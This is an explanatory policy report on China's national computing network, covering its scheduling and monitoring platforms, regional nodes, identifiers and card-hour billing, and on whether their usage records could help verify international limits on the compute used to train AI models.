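# Scheduling platforms and usage data in China's national computing network as tools for verifying limits on AI training

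## China's national computing network and the idea of a limit on training runs

China's national computing network (全国一体化算力网) is a government programme to link the country's data centres, so that officials can see how much computing capacity exists and customers in one region can use machines in another. State telecom operators, local authorities and a state laboratory in Shenzhen run software platforms for it. The platforms gather data on machines and customers, and some of them also assign jobs. If governments agreed to limit the computing used to train any one AI model, someone would have to check that developers complied. The platforms' data, though collected for other purposes, might help with this because China already collects records on much of its AI hardware.

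Such limits are under discussion in 2026 because AI systems have become more capable very quickly, and many researchers, including some at AI companies, doubt that anyone could control much more capable ones. The largest training runs are an obvious target for an agreement because they use large numbers of chips for weeks, and chips are easier to count than ideas or code.

### Training, running and the FLOP

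The kind of AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. A computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. In the biggest runs, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months. After training, the developer can run the model on chips to answer users' questions, which doesn't change the parameters. Engineers call this inference. One answer takes very little computing, but a popular model produces an enormous number of them.

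Training and running a model both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token. Training takes about six, because the computer must also work out how to change every parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is the same whether a developer uses 1,000 chips for a hundred days or 10,000 of the same chips for ten, which is why people who propose limits tend to write them in FLOP. A limit on the number of chips or on spending would allow more computation with each new generation of hardware.

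Data centre operators, however, state their capacity as a speed. Chinese documents often use "P", short for petaFLOPS, which is 10^15 operations a second; 1,000 P make one EFLOPS, or 10^18 operations a second. An official Chinese glossary, *名词解释*, equates one EFLOPS with the output of about two million ordinary laptops. Multiplying a machine's speed in FLOPS by its running time in seconds gives the total number of operations, in FLOP. A machine of 1 P running at full speed for a day (86,400 seconds) performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

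A larger example comes from the western city of Chongqing, where the government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) sets a target of 100,000 P (100 EFLOPS) of schedulable AI computing by 2027. If all of it worked on one job at full rated speed, it would complete a very large run of 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, or about twelve days. This would not happen in practice, because no cluster reaches its rated speed and the planned capacity includes machines in distant Xinjiang as well as Chongqing's own. The calculation still gives a sense of how a capacity figure relates to a limit on total computation.

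Distinguishing training models from running them is important here because the same chips can do both, and running models now takes a huge amount of computing. China's models handled more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, over a thousand times the volume of two years earlier, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026). If, for illustration, each token passed through 50 billion parameters, running the models would take 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP a day, or about as much computing each week as a 10^26 FLOP training run. A regulator who knew only how heavily a region's chips were used therefore could not tell whether anyone there had trained a large model.

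### How the network arose

The programme began because China's data centres stood mostly in the rich eastern regions, where the customers are. *东数”真正“西算”还要过几关* (环球网, 2023) reported that about 80% of the data centres in use in 2023 were in the largest cities and in the provinces around the main internet exchange points. Land and electricity cost less in the west, which also has a cooler climate and plenty of wind, solar and hydropower, but much less local demand for computing. In May 2021 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, and other central departments published a scheme called "East Data, West Computing" to build computing hubs and send eastern work to them.

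China approved the full layout of eight national hubs, containing ten data centre clusters, on 17 February 2022 (Wang, 2022, *Green Light for Mega Project to Ramp Up Computing Capacity*). Three hubs are in the east: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, and the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area. Yicai Global's *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country's West* counts the other five as western: Chengdu-Chongqing, Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. Sun Wei, an NDRC official whom the State Council of China quoted at the time, compared the project to the canals that carry southern water north and the lines that carry western electricity east.

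The comparison holds only for jobs that can tolerate delay. This excludes remote surgery, because a surgeon cannot wait for a signal to cross the country and back. Zhang Xianghong, who leads the working group on data infrastructure standards, gave training as an example of work that can "wait in line" in an interview for *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026). In the planners' view, then, large training jobs are among those best suited to the shared network.

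The hubs did not form a network on their own, because different owners had built to different standards and customers could not easily move between data centres. Chinese officials and journalists call this problem "computing silos". In December 2023 five central authorities, including the NDRC and the new National Data Administration, issued implementation opinions on speeding up an integrated national network. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reported that by the end of 2025 the hubs were to account for more than 60% of the country's new computing capacity, and computing was to become cheaper and easier to use. South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year* reported that the authorities also wanted green energy to supply at least 80% of the computing centres' power.

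The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology followed in 2025 with an action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, for connecting what it calls public computing, roughly the capacity on offer to outside customers. The ministry wanted national, regional and industry platforms in place by 2026 and standardised connections across the country by 2028. The National Data Administration has its own monitoring system for its side of the programme. The 15th Five-Year Plan, the central planning document for 2026 to 2030, commits the government to building "a computing power monitoring and scheduling platform" (in Euclera's English translation) and to writing standards for pooling, connecting, monitoring and scheduling computing resources.

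None of this is intended to limit AI training. The same five-year plan provides for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" AI clusters, and the ministry's 2025 plan promotes joint training across clusters of up to 100,000 chips from different makers, for models with up to ten trillion parameters. *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (Xiong, 2026) puts China's AI computing at 2,185 EFLOPS in mid-2026. EHangzhou's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026) reports that the ministry's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, more than four times as much.

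### Idle machines in a shortage

The planners want to reduce waste. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, explained why in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the new five-year plan. Local governments had rushed to build data centres to meet digitalisation targets, often without checking whether anyone nearby needed them. American export controls had also made advanced chips scarce. In Schaefer's view, the state can do little more to speed up Chinese chipmaking, but it can send work to underused data centres and stop officials from building more in the wrong places.

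China has a shortage of computing as well as idle capacity. Tang Daosheng, who runs the cloud business of the technology company Tencent, told China Securities Journal (中国证券报, 2026) that the company had never had quite enough computing. Tencent's capital spending grew only 3% in 2025, below its own target, because it could not buy the chips it wanted. Shortage and idle capacity can coexist because a model developer wants thousands of good chips in one place with fast links between them, and a half-empty county data centre with a few racks of older hardware does not help much. Pooling may bring some of that scattered capacity into use, but it seems less likely to relieve the shortage at the top end, where the largest training runs take place.

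### Monitoring, scheduling and trading

Official announcements tend to group monitoring, scheduling and trading together, though they produce different data. Monitoring means collecting figures on capacity and use, which an operator can do without interfering with anyone's computing jobs. Scheduling means deciding which machine will run a customer's job, so a scheduling platform needs at least some description of the job. Trading means advertising, pricing and selling computing, which produces orders and bills. A construction plan for the ministry's network, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, assigns trading and task scheduling to a customer-facing service centre and the monitoring of operations to a separate system.

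Monitoring has advanced furthest. By September 2026, all 31 provincial-level platforms were being connected to the ministry's China Computing Platform, up from ten in August 2025. Lin (林, 2026) reported in *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* that China had achieved integrated national monitoring, which was meant to fix problems including an unclear count of the country's computing resources and late monitoring data. The platform also has a trading layer, a "computing supermarket" where more than 200 providers list some 2,000 products. Lin mentions integrated scheduling only as one of the next steps.

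Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, the Shenzhen institute that hosts a national test platform, expects those steps to take a long time. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) records the three stages Gao described in July. The first, pooling resources in one database updated in real time, was about 70% complete. In the second, which Gao expected over the following five years, the network would start coordinating jobs among selected participants, at first inside companies or between firms that already cooperate. The third, in which jobs move freely among providers without users knowing where the work happens, could take "one or two decades". For now, a national platform mostly monitors machines, and their owners decide what to run.

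### Three meanings of utilization

Even good monitoring can mislead, because "utilization" has several meanings and reports often do not specify which one they use. If tenants have rented 80 P of a data centre's rated capacity of 100 P, its allocation rate is 80%. That rate measures contracted capacity, so it would be the same even if the tenants left the machines idle.

The rented chips' reported device utilization, the share of time they are busy, is 90%. The most common measure counts a chip as busy whenever any program is running on it, even if the program uses a small part of the chip or spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other machines.

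Now suppose one tenant is using all 80 P to train a model, and the chips do the arithmetic the model requires at a rate of 32 P. The job's model FLOP utilization is then 40%. Only this last measure gives the size of the run directly. At 32 P, a day of training takes about 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP. Someone who had only the allocation rate, and assumed that rented chips work at full speed, would get 6.9 × 10^21, which is 2.5 times the true figure. Correcting for the 90% device reading would lower that estimate by only 10%.

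Two measures of utilization in China cannot be used to calculate FLOP. The first is "data centre utilization", which the glossary that compares an EFLOPS to laptops defines as the share of racks in use. A full rack may hold machines that nobody has rented, let alone used. Officials nevertheless rely on this measure. Under the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), a plan by six Chinese authorities that CSET translated, new projects face closer scrutiny in areas where it falls below 50%. The second is the "cloud utilization rate", which Schaefer puts at about 28% for China and roughly 60% for the United States. It concerns how far organisations have moved from their own machines to rented ones.

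### From better use to a limit

A scheduling platform has to find a suitable machine that is free now, at a price the customer will pay. Checking a training-run limit would mean adding up all the computing that went into one model, possibly over months. The two tasks use some of the same records, such as who rented which chips and for how long. The ministry's 2025 plan encourages providers to sell computing by the "card-hour", one chip for one hour, and a complete set of card-hour bills would show roughly the most computing a customer could have done on rented machines.

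Verifying a limit requires more complete and accurate data than scheduling does, however. A platform that covers about 70% of the country's AI computing is useful for finding spare machines, and an error of a factor of two in how hard they are working may do little harm. But the missing 30% could contain a training run that exceeds the limit. Customers can also combine capacity without help from any platform. Fang Lei, who heads the computing provider DataCanvas (九章云极), told China Securities Journal that a company building a large model might rent from several providers and connect the sites with fast private links. Fang thought the customer should manage the combination because it cares most about the cost. Each provider would then have an accurate record of its own share, but finding the size of the whole run would require matching the records to the same customer and model.

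## What a verifier would need from usage records

Governments police money laundering partly through banks, which must identify their customers, keep records of transactions and report suspicious ones. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar role for companies that rent out computing. A developer that trains a large model on rented chips leaves traces in the provider's records, and far fewer companies can supply that many chips than can offer bank accounts.

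Heim and colleagues propose two roles for cloud providers that matter for a training-run limit. As record keepers, providers would keep data on customers and their use of machines, and give it to a regulator when the law required it. As verifiers, they would check what customers told them, for example that someone who had declared several small training runs was not doing one large one. The paper is mainly about American cloud companies, and its case study is a 2023 executive order, since revoked, that set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run.

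### What providers already know

Heim and colleagues argue that providers could do most of this with data they already hold for billing and maintenance. They drew on providers' privacy policies and six interviews with large and small companies. Some kinds of data would be easier for a customer to falsify than others.

| Kind of data | Examples | Did providers collect it in 2024? | Could a customer falsify it? |
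|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, address, payment details | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | By altering the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine readings | Chip utilization, memory traffic | Some did | By altering the job, probably at a cost in speed |
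| Job contents | Code, training data | No, by design | Does not apply |

Billing data are the most reliable usage records, because even a customer that gives a false name cannot easily use 10,000 chips when the provider's own system has assigned it 1,000.

They are also enough for the simplest kind of compute accounting, estimating how many FLOP a customer has used. Suppose a tenant rents 10,000 chips, each rated at 1 P, for 30 days. The chips could perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at full rated speed, or about 1.0 × 10^25 at a more realistic 40%. The provider can therefore establish, without knowing anything about the job, that the tenant cannot have completed a 10^26 FLOP training run on those machines alone. Readings from on-chip counters, or measurements of memory traffic and power draw, would narrow the estimate.

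A ceiling of this kind can show that a customer stayed within the limit, but not that it went over. A customer with ten times as many chips could have exceeded the limit, or could have spent the month answering users' questions. To tell which, the provider would need workload classification, which means inferring from outside what kind of job a chip is running. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to occupy tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with characteristic traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. They suggested that the provider ask big customers what they are doing, compare the answers with the readings, and investigate any mismatch. They thought this was probably feasible for large jobs, but doubted that published classifiers would be as accurate in commercial data centres.

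The proposal is weaker where the developer owns the data centre or has close financial ties to the provider, as many leading AI companies do. Both parties then gain from fast progress, and Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections here. They also want the rules to cover a company's use of its own machines, so that companies can't avoid them by calling the work internal.

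### When the suspect is a government

A cloud customer who wants to hide a training run has to fool the provider, but a government may be able to order the provider to help hide it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this harder case, with the United States and China checking each other as the main example. They imagine a state that spends billions of dollars on a forbidden project and perhaps billions more on hiding it. Such a state could accept inefficiencies that a company would avoid. They think that if it let training run perhaps 20% slower, it might make the work look like inference to someone who saw only external measurements such as power draw.

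Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, organise the problem around what a government declares. It reports its large clusters and what they have been doing, and the verifier has to find out whether the declarations are true and whether anything is missing. They describe six largely independent "layers" of verification:

- security features built into AI chips, which could keep trustworthy logs of the chips' activity
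- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power draw, combined with checks on the declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each layer could in principle do all the verification by itself, so using several would give a verifier some protection if one failed. The technical layers need considerable research and new equipment before anyone could rely on them against a state. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but their reliability is unclear because a government might involve only a small, loyal group in a violation.

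This scheme uses a provider's ordinary records only as a supplement, through workload classification and financial audits, rather than as a separate layer. Baker and colleagues consider classification too coarse to complete any of the main checks. Lennart Heim co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 proposal, which gave provider data a much larger role. The difference is probably because the adversaries are mostly customers in the earlier paper and states in the later one.

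Harack, Trager and colleagues go further in the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, assuming the worst on four points: developers can spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms quickly reduce the computing needed for a given ability, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover that work too. On these assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their preferred designs include a neutral data centre, built and guarded by both sides, where software would examine one side's confidential records and report to the other only whether the records show compliance with the rules.

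### Completeness, resolution and authenticity

These works suggest three tests for any collection of usage records: completeness, resolution and authenticity. The tests condense several proposals about cloud companies and treaties in general, so any conclusions drawn from them about China's scheduling platforms are inferences.

The records are complete if they cover every cluster large enough to carry out a forbidden run, or a substantial part of one. A platform could cover 98% of China's AI computing capacity and still miss such a cluster. A 10^26 FLOP run lasting 90 days at 40% of rated speed would occupy about 32 EFLOPS of hardware, only 1.5% of the country's capacity in mid-2026.

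Scher and Thiergart would look for missing clusters by tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and a register could record each chip's owner and location from the factory onwards. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, check that a random sample of the chips was there, and perhaps leave cameras to show whether anyone later moved the chips. It is hard to decide which sites are small enough to ignore. Baker and colleagues concentrate on work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Scher and Thiergart fear that a verifier may have to watch sites with only hundreds of chips, because developers are getting better at training across several locations. It therefore matters a great deal which owners may stay unconnected to a Chinese platform and whether the exemptions depend on size.

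Usage records need enough resolution for a verifier to pick out one training run and estimate its size. This means connecting particular chips to a customer or job, separating training from inference, and adding up the FLOP over the weeks or months the run lasts. A platform that received only one average utilization figure a month from each data centre would not have enough detail, even if every figure were exact.

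The method Scher and Thiergart describe can check a limit without the verifier seeing the run. The operator accounts for what most of its chips were doing and argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. For example, a data centre with 20,000 chips of 1 P each could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at full rated speed. If the operator can account for 90% of the chip-hours, at most 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP remains unexplained, which is well below a limit of 10^26. But ten such data centres, each with 10% unexplained, would together leave 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so someone has to add up the unexplained compute for the whole country.

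Records can also leave gaps even when nobody has falsified them. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who reports a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips have performed 1.5 × 10^25. A verifier comparing the two figures would see 50% more computing than declared, which might come entirely from repeated calculations or partly from an undeclared job.

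The verifier needs good reason to believe the readings are authentic. A utilization figure may pass from a chip through the provider's software and database to the platform, and then to the verifier. Anyone who controls one of these steps may be able to change the figure. Baker and colleagues therefore propose using measuring devices that both sides have examined. They also propose rerunning randomly chosen pieces of a declared training run on trusted machines to see whether the results match.

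Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler way to use readings such as power draw. An inspector briefly examines the code of a permitted job while recording its readings, and later compares new readings with that baseline. If they differ too much, the inspector asks to see the code again. This illustrates their report's broader point that access can often replace technology. An inspector who is allowed to read the code doesn't need a sophisticated sensor to infer what it does, though few governments would readily let a foreigner read it.

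A set of records has to pass all three tests. Baker and colleagues point out that a party that wants to cheat will choose the route least likely to get it caught, so the weakest part of a verification system roughly determines how strong the system is. Excellent telemetry from every registered cluster would do little to deter someone who had an unregistered one.

### Can records made for a market be upgraded?

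One reason to build on existing records is that they already supply much of what a verification system needs. Any such system needs a list of machines, the identities of their users, and a routine for operators to submit data. A computing market needs these too, and the companies in it have commercial reasons to maintain them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set up registers of chips and their uses in less than a year, while secure monitoring hardware would take several years to develop and install. A country that already registers its data centres and customers could set up the registers even sooner.

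The records needn't be precise to be useful. Billing data would put an upper limit on each customer's computing use, which would be enough to clear the great majority, because few customers rent thousands of chips for months. The regulator could ask the remaining few to declare what they were doing, then seek machine readings or an inspection if a declaration looked doubtful. Someone who wanted to hide a run would have to keep the bills consistent with the power readings and network traffic for as long as the run lasted, and keep the staff quiet. Records from before any limit existed would also help, because they would show what normal use looks like and nobody had a reason to hide a training run in them.

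Sceptics can reply that market records cover only computing that is sold. A company that trains a model on its own chips generates no bill, and the largest developers are the most likely to own their clusters. Billing ceilings are also most useful for small customers, who matter least to a verifier. A firm that rents enough chips to serve a popular chatbot will have a ceiling far above any plausible training limit, whether or not it trains anything.

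Bills are reliable partly because the provider wants payment for every chip-hour and the tenant doesn't want to pay for chips it never used, so each has a reason to correct the other's errors. If both want to conceal a training run, that protection disappears. They can agree on a false description of the job, and the bill may still balance.

Harack and colleagues note that a state can easily prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but will struggle to prove that it lacks one. Even a perfect record of all the computing that providers sold would not prove that nobody did any other computing. More detailed telemetry from the same machines would not help, because the missing evidence is about other machines.

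The sceptics are right about machines that nobody rents out, because better billing data would not cover them. A government would have to extend the reporting duty to everyone who owns a large cluster, as Heim and colleagues recommend. For rented machines, the case for upgrading billing data seems stronger than the case against it, as long as the provider has no interest in helping the tenant cheat. Whether a verifier can count on that depends largely on whether the verifier is Chinese or foreign.

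### Domestic regulators and foreign verifiers

A domestic regulator monitoring tenants can use the provider as an independent source of evidence. It can order every owner of a large cluster to register, then look for any who haven't by comparing the register with electricity connections, customs declarations and tax returns. If the readings from a job are ambiguous, the regulator can demand the provider's logs or question the tenant. It can also make unannounced inspections and punish companies for lying. Legal power over everyone involved makes each of the three tests easier to apply, though it doesn't guarantee success.

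A foreign verifier has none of these powers unless a treaty grants them, and the government that supplies the data may itself be responsible for the forbidden training run. Heim and colleagues worried that a developer and a provider belonging to the same firm might collude, and a foreign verifier can face the same problem with a whole country. State telecom operators run some of China's scheduling platforms, so a foreign government could not safely treat a data centre, the platform that monitors it and the regulator above them as independent sources. Their records might agree only because all three had followed the same instruction.

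More detailed records can make a foreign verifier's job harder, because they are harder to share. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the information that would demonstrate compliance may also be useful to a rival. Saddam Hussein, for example, continued to obstruct United Nations weapons inspectors because he was concerned that inspections would expose the apparatus that protected his regime. With AI, a list of chip locations might help an enemy choose targets, and detailed logs might reveal how a company trains its models. A domestic regulator would normally welcome more detail, but a government negotiating a treaty may refuse to give a foreign verifier the detailed readings it needs, even if secrecy laws allow it.

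A verifier could rely less on usage records if the connections between chips were restricted. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. A group could still answer users' text questions, but the slow links would make it very inefficient for many groups to train a model together. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment without needing to see any code. Harack and colleagues think such blunt measures would reveal little sensitive information, but they would also hamper permitted work and probably could not enforce a complete ban on very large models.

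A foreign verifier could still use domestic records as declarations to check against other evidence. If a platform listed the number of chips at a site, another government could compare that figure with chip sales, satellite images and its own intelligence. A mismatch would justify asking for an explanation or an inspection, but even accurate chip counts would not show what the chips had been used for.

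The records could also affect who takes the blame for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that international rules could expect a cloud provider or host government to detect a violation on its own machines or territory before a foreign verifier does, and to report it. If it stays silent, others may reasonably suspect that it was involved. China's platforms could therefore be useful even if no foreigner sees their raw data, because a government that monitors its data centres closely will find it harder to claim ignorance of a company's forbidden training run.

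## Who runs the scheduling platforms and what the rules make them collect

Several organisations each run part of China's national computing network. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has two national systems, a state laboratory hosts another, and telecom operators and local governments run their own platforms. A data centre can belong to several of these or to none. What the central government could learn about a large training run therefore depends on which platform, if any, handled the job and what that platform has to report.

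### The platforms and their owners

| Platform | Who runs it | Monitoring or scheduling? |
|---|---|---|
| China Computing Platform | Public and private partners, under the industry ministry | Mainly monitoring, with a marketplace |
| National test platform | Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | Mainly monitoring so far |
| National interconnection node | The industry ministry's system | Identifiers, monitoring and market information |
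| Regional and industry nodes | Local companies and public institutions | Both |
| Xirang, the "computing-network brain" and CubeAI | China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom | Scheduling, with monitoring of connected machines |
| National supercomputing internet | Scnet.cn | Scheduling |
| City and provincial platforms | Local governments and their partners | Varies |

The ministry treats its own two systems as separate. In an August 2026 notice on AI service companies, it named the national hubs, the interconnection nodes and China Computing Platform individually and promised support for firms that connect to any of them.

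China Computing Platform comes closest to pure monitoring. Central and local governments, state-owned companies and private investors founded it, according to *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025). The plan in 2025 was to connect all 31 provincial-level regions by 2028. The ministry then sped up the schedule. A ministry notice from January 2026 called for automated monitoring of computing resources in every province, and at "key computing companies", by the end of the year, according to Li (李, 2026) of Securities Daily.

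Lin says the platform has since collected several billion monitoring records, but these aren't necessarily detailed. A thousand data centres that each sent ten figures a minute would produce more than five billion records in a year, and none would have to identify a customer or a job.

Peng Cheng Laboratory's test platform is meant to do both monitoring and scheduling, but under its director's timetable most of the scheduling will come later. The laboratory also leads an older project, China Computing Net (中国算力网). In its 2025 action plan, the industry ministry wanted to bring this network, the supercomputing internet and the platforms of cities and companies up to common standards. The ministry was therefore adding a layer to existing systems, whose owners recorded things in their own ways.

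That layer is the interconnection system, which officials call "1+M+N" for its one national node, M regional nodes and N industry nodes. The national node was already working when the ministry invited applications for the others in February 2026. After expert review, the ministry approved regional nodes in 17 provincial-level regions in a notice dated 20 August 2026, which left 14 regions without one.

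Local companies and public institutions build and run the nodes. In Guizhou, a south-western province with many data centres, the operators are the local branches of China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, together with the provincial power grid (*Guizhou named among first national computing power interconnection hubs*, 2026). Three of these four companies also sell computing, so they will handle records about their own business. For industry nodes, Shanghai's March 2026 call for applications required the builder to have registered capital of at least 50 million yuan and the operator to have a telecom licence, unless the operator was a public institution.

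The telecom operators also have scheduling platforms for their own business. The best overview is *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）*, from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院), a research institute under the industry ministry. China Telecom's Xirang (息壤) and China Mobile's "computing-network brain" (算网大脑) manage the operators' own machines and other owners' spare capacity. China Unicom's CubeAI pools processors of different makes and selects both the machine and the network route for a job.

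An outside data centre that joins such a platform may reveal a lot to the operator. China Telecom's cloud company, Tianyi Cloud (天翼云), offers a gateway that puts all of a data centre's computing, storage and network equipment under one scheduler and tracks its use in real time. Private clouds have also joined state platforms. In 2023 CAICT and China Telecom launched a scheduling platform with links to Huawei Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, as Liao (2023) reported in *CAICT, China Telecom Unveil Country's First National Computing Power Scheduling Platform*. CAICT helps build some of the systems it writes about, and China Central Television quoted CAICT's chief engineer praising China Computing Platform. CAICT's claims of success therefore need some caution, though it is well placed to know how the parts fit together.

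The national supercomputing internet first served a different kind of customer, such as universities that needed scientific computing. By late 2024 it connected more than 20 computing centres in 14 provinces and had over 120,000 users, according to a China Daily profile. It schedules jobs across these centres, and its staff have worked on common standards for metering, billing and settlement. Such standards would matter to a verifier, who could not safely add together bills from centres that count chip-hours differently.

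Local platforms are the hardest to classify. Shanghai has a city platform for monitoring and scheduling and an interconnection platform for the Yangtze River Delta. In June 2026, the city's data bureau and communications administration issued a joint call to recruit partner companies for both. Chongqing's 2026 plan makes the city's big-data and planning departments responsible for linking its "western" scheduling platform with others around the country. Xiamen has published a common interface document for data centres that send daily indicators to its platform.

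Shenzhen's platform is much larger. According to CAICT, it has more than 130 pools of machines across China and over 17,000 P of AI computing, an average of roughly 130 P per pool. At 40% of rated speed, a pool of that size would perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, or 0.4% of a 10^26 FLOP run. Some pools must be bigger than the average, but a city platform's large total can come mostly from clusters too small to worry about individually.

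### Inside a regional node

The ministry's 2026 construction plan divides a node's work among six core systems and gives some of them to a regulator.

| Core system | What it does | Who builds it for a regional node |
|---|---|---|
| Service centre | Registers providers, takes requests, handles trading and task scheduling | Companies |
| Identifier management | Assigns compute identifiers and looks them up | Communications administration |
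| Resource aggregation | Connects providers' machines through standard interfaces | Companies |
| Computing selection | Stores machine and network parameters and recommends matches | Companies |
| Operation security monitoring | Collects business information in real time | Communications administration |
| Security protection | Scans for weaknesses and guards the node against attack | Not specified |

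The communications administrations are the industry ministry's provincial offices, so they answer to the ministry and not to the provincial government. Together with local industry departments, they organise companies to build the three systems that serve the market. They build the identifier and operation monitoring systems themselves, and the plan calls this work supervision (监管).

The operation security monitoring system (算力运行安全监测系统) is the part of the design most relevant to a training-run limit. It collects information in real time through "identifier gateways", which connect a provider's machines to the network. The information comes from the machines, the platforms that sell them, the scheduling of jobs between providers, and the applications that run on the machines. A regulator with information from all four sources could in principle compare them. For example, if a provider's machines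 were busy for a month but the selling platform had no matching orders, the regulator could ask why.

Keeping the monitoring system separate from the market systems gives the regulator its own copy of the data, which helps guard against the collusion that worried Heim and colleagues. In Guizhou, for example, a regulator that had to rely on the service centre's reports would be letting computing suppliers supervise themselves.

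However, the plan includes no method for proving that the data a provider's software reports about its machines is accurate. The ministry wanted monitoring to help keep the supply of computing stable, and the 2025 action plan lists it alongside backup systems and emergency drills. Officials don't need to know what a cluster was computing to tell whether it has failed.

Industry nodes, which have neither of the two supervisory systems, connect to the regional node and accept supervision from the local authorities. How well this works will depend on the regional node, and 14 provincial-level regions still had no approved regional node in August 2026.

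### One job, from registration to the bill

Suppose a company in Hubei province wants 512 AI chips for ten days to train a modest model. Before the company makes a request, a data centre registers as a provider with the regional service centre. After the service centre certifies the provider, the node's identifier system assigns a compute identifier (算力标识) to the provider's resources. The node files the identifier with the national node and adds it to a regional library, and the resources can then go on sale.

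The identifier works somewhat like a web address. Under the action plan, it encodes the resource's owner, industry, location, type and specification. CAICT's version, called a C-URL, can also describe the network route to the machines. The gateway adds changing information such as current load, so a scheduler can tell what the resource is and whether it is available.

The ministry intends to give identifiers to pools of machines and to virtual machines, containers (packages that hold a program and the software it needs) and programming interfaces, but not to individual chips. A tenant might rent a virtual machine that has its own identifier while the chips it runs on belong to a larger pool. The identifier library could therefore help a verifier find resources and their owners, but it would not provide the chip register that Scher and Thiergart proposed.

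The company next sends its request to the service centre. Hubei's platform, as CAICT describes it, offers two options. The customer can rent servers or chips and manage the work itself, or it can submit a task, such as training a large model or running a simulation, and let the scheduler choose the machines. A customer that submits a task has to declare what kind of work it is, while one that rents 512 chips can ask for them without saying what they are for. A developer with its own engineers will probably prefer to rent.

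The service centre then searches for a match, using the aggregation system's data on available machines and the selection system's data on prices, specifications and network routes. Hubei's scheduler can give priority to low cost, short running time, security, low network delay or renewable electricity. For a ten-day training job it may well choose a cheaper site far away, but the 512 chips need fast links between them, which rules out most combinations of scattered machines. Chip type also matters, because software written for one maker's chips may need substantial changes before it runs on another's.

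*Survey on Wise Scheduling in Computing Power Network* (Li Yibo, Li Xiaoping and colleagues, 2024) treats scheduling as a mathematical matching problem, in which a schedule assigns each of n tasks to one of m resources. The scheduler discards pairings that break a constraint, such as a deadline or a rule about private data, and looks for the schedule that scores best on time, cost or some other goal. Even 10 tasks and 20 resources allow 20^10, or about 10 trillion, possible schedules, so schedulers rely heavily on rules of thumb, such as running the most urgent job first.

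To solve this problem, a scheduler needs information about the type and amount of hardware a job requires, its expected running time, its deadline and its budget. Li Yibo and colleagues also include the task's function, but they do not require its total FLOP. The scheduler does not need that total because its decisions depend only on when the machines will be free again.

While a job is running, machines can break, customers can revise their requests, and the work can take longer than expected. The scheduler may then move the job or change its finishing time, which Li Yibo and colleagues treat as a normal part of a loop of planning, scheduling and execution. After such a change, the original order is a poor guide to how much computing the job used. The scheduler's log of where the job ran would be much better, if the operator keeps it.

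Finally, the provider bills the company for card-hours, which would total 122,880 if the company used all 512 chips for all ten days. Combined with the chip's specification, which can be found from the identifier, this total gives an upper limit on the job's computation. At 1 P per chip, the limit is 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Card-hours already appear in national statistics. According to Li, public AI computing services had used 1.407 billion of them by December 2025. If that figure covers one year, it equals about 160,000 chips in use around the clock.

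CAICT expects sellers to move away from this kind of bill and increasingly charge for results, such as a finished film scene or the tokens that a model processes. Some companies already charge in credits called "computing beans" (算力豆). Pricing by result is convenient for customers, but the invoice doesn't show chip-hours. The platform will presumably still count them to pay whoever owns the machines, so a regulator would do better to ask for the settlement records between companies.

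### What goes up to the national node

Operators have no obvious reason to share most of the information that a scheduler uses for a job. A regional node sends two kinds of data to the national node. Its aggregation system exchanges information about resources, which lets the ministry see what capacity exists across the network. The regional node also collects and reports monitoring information about the market.

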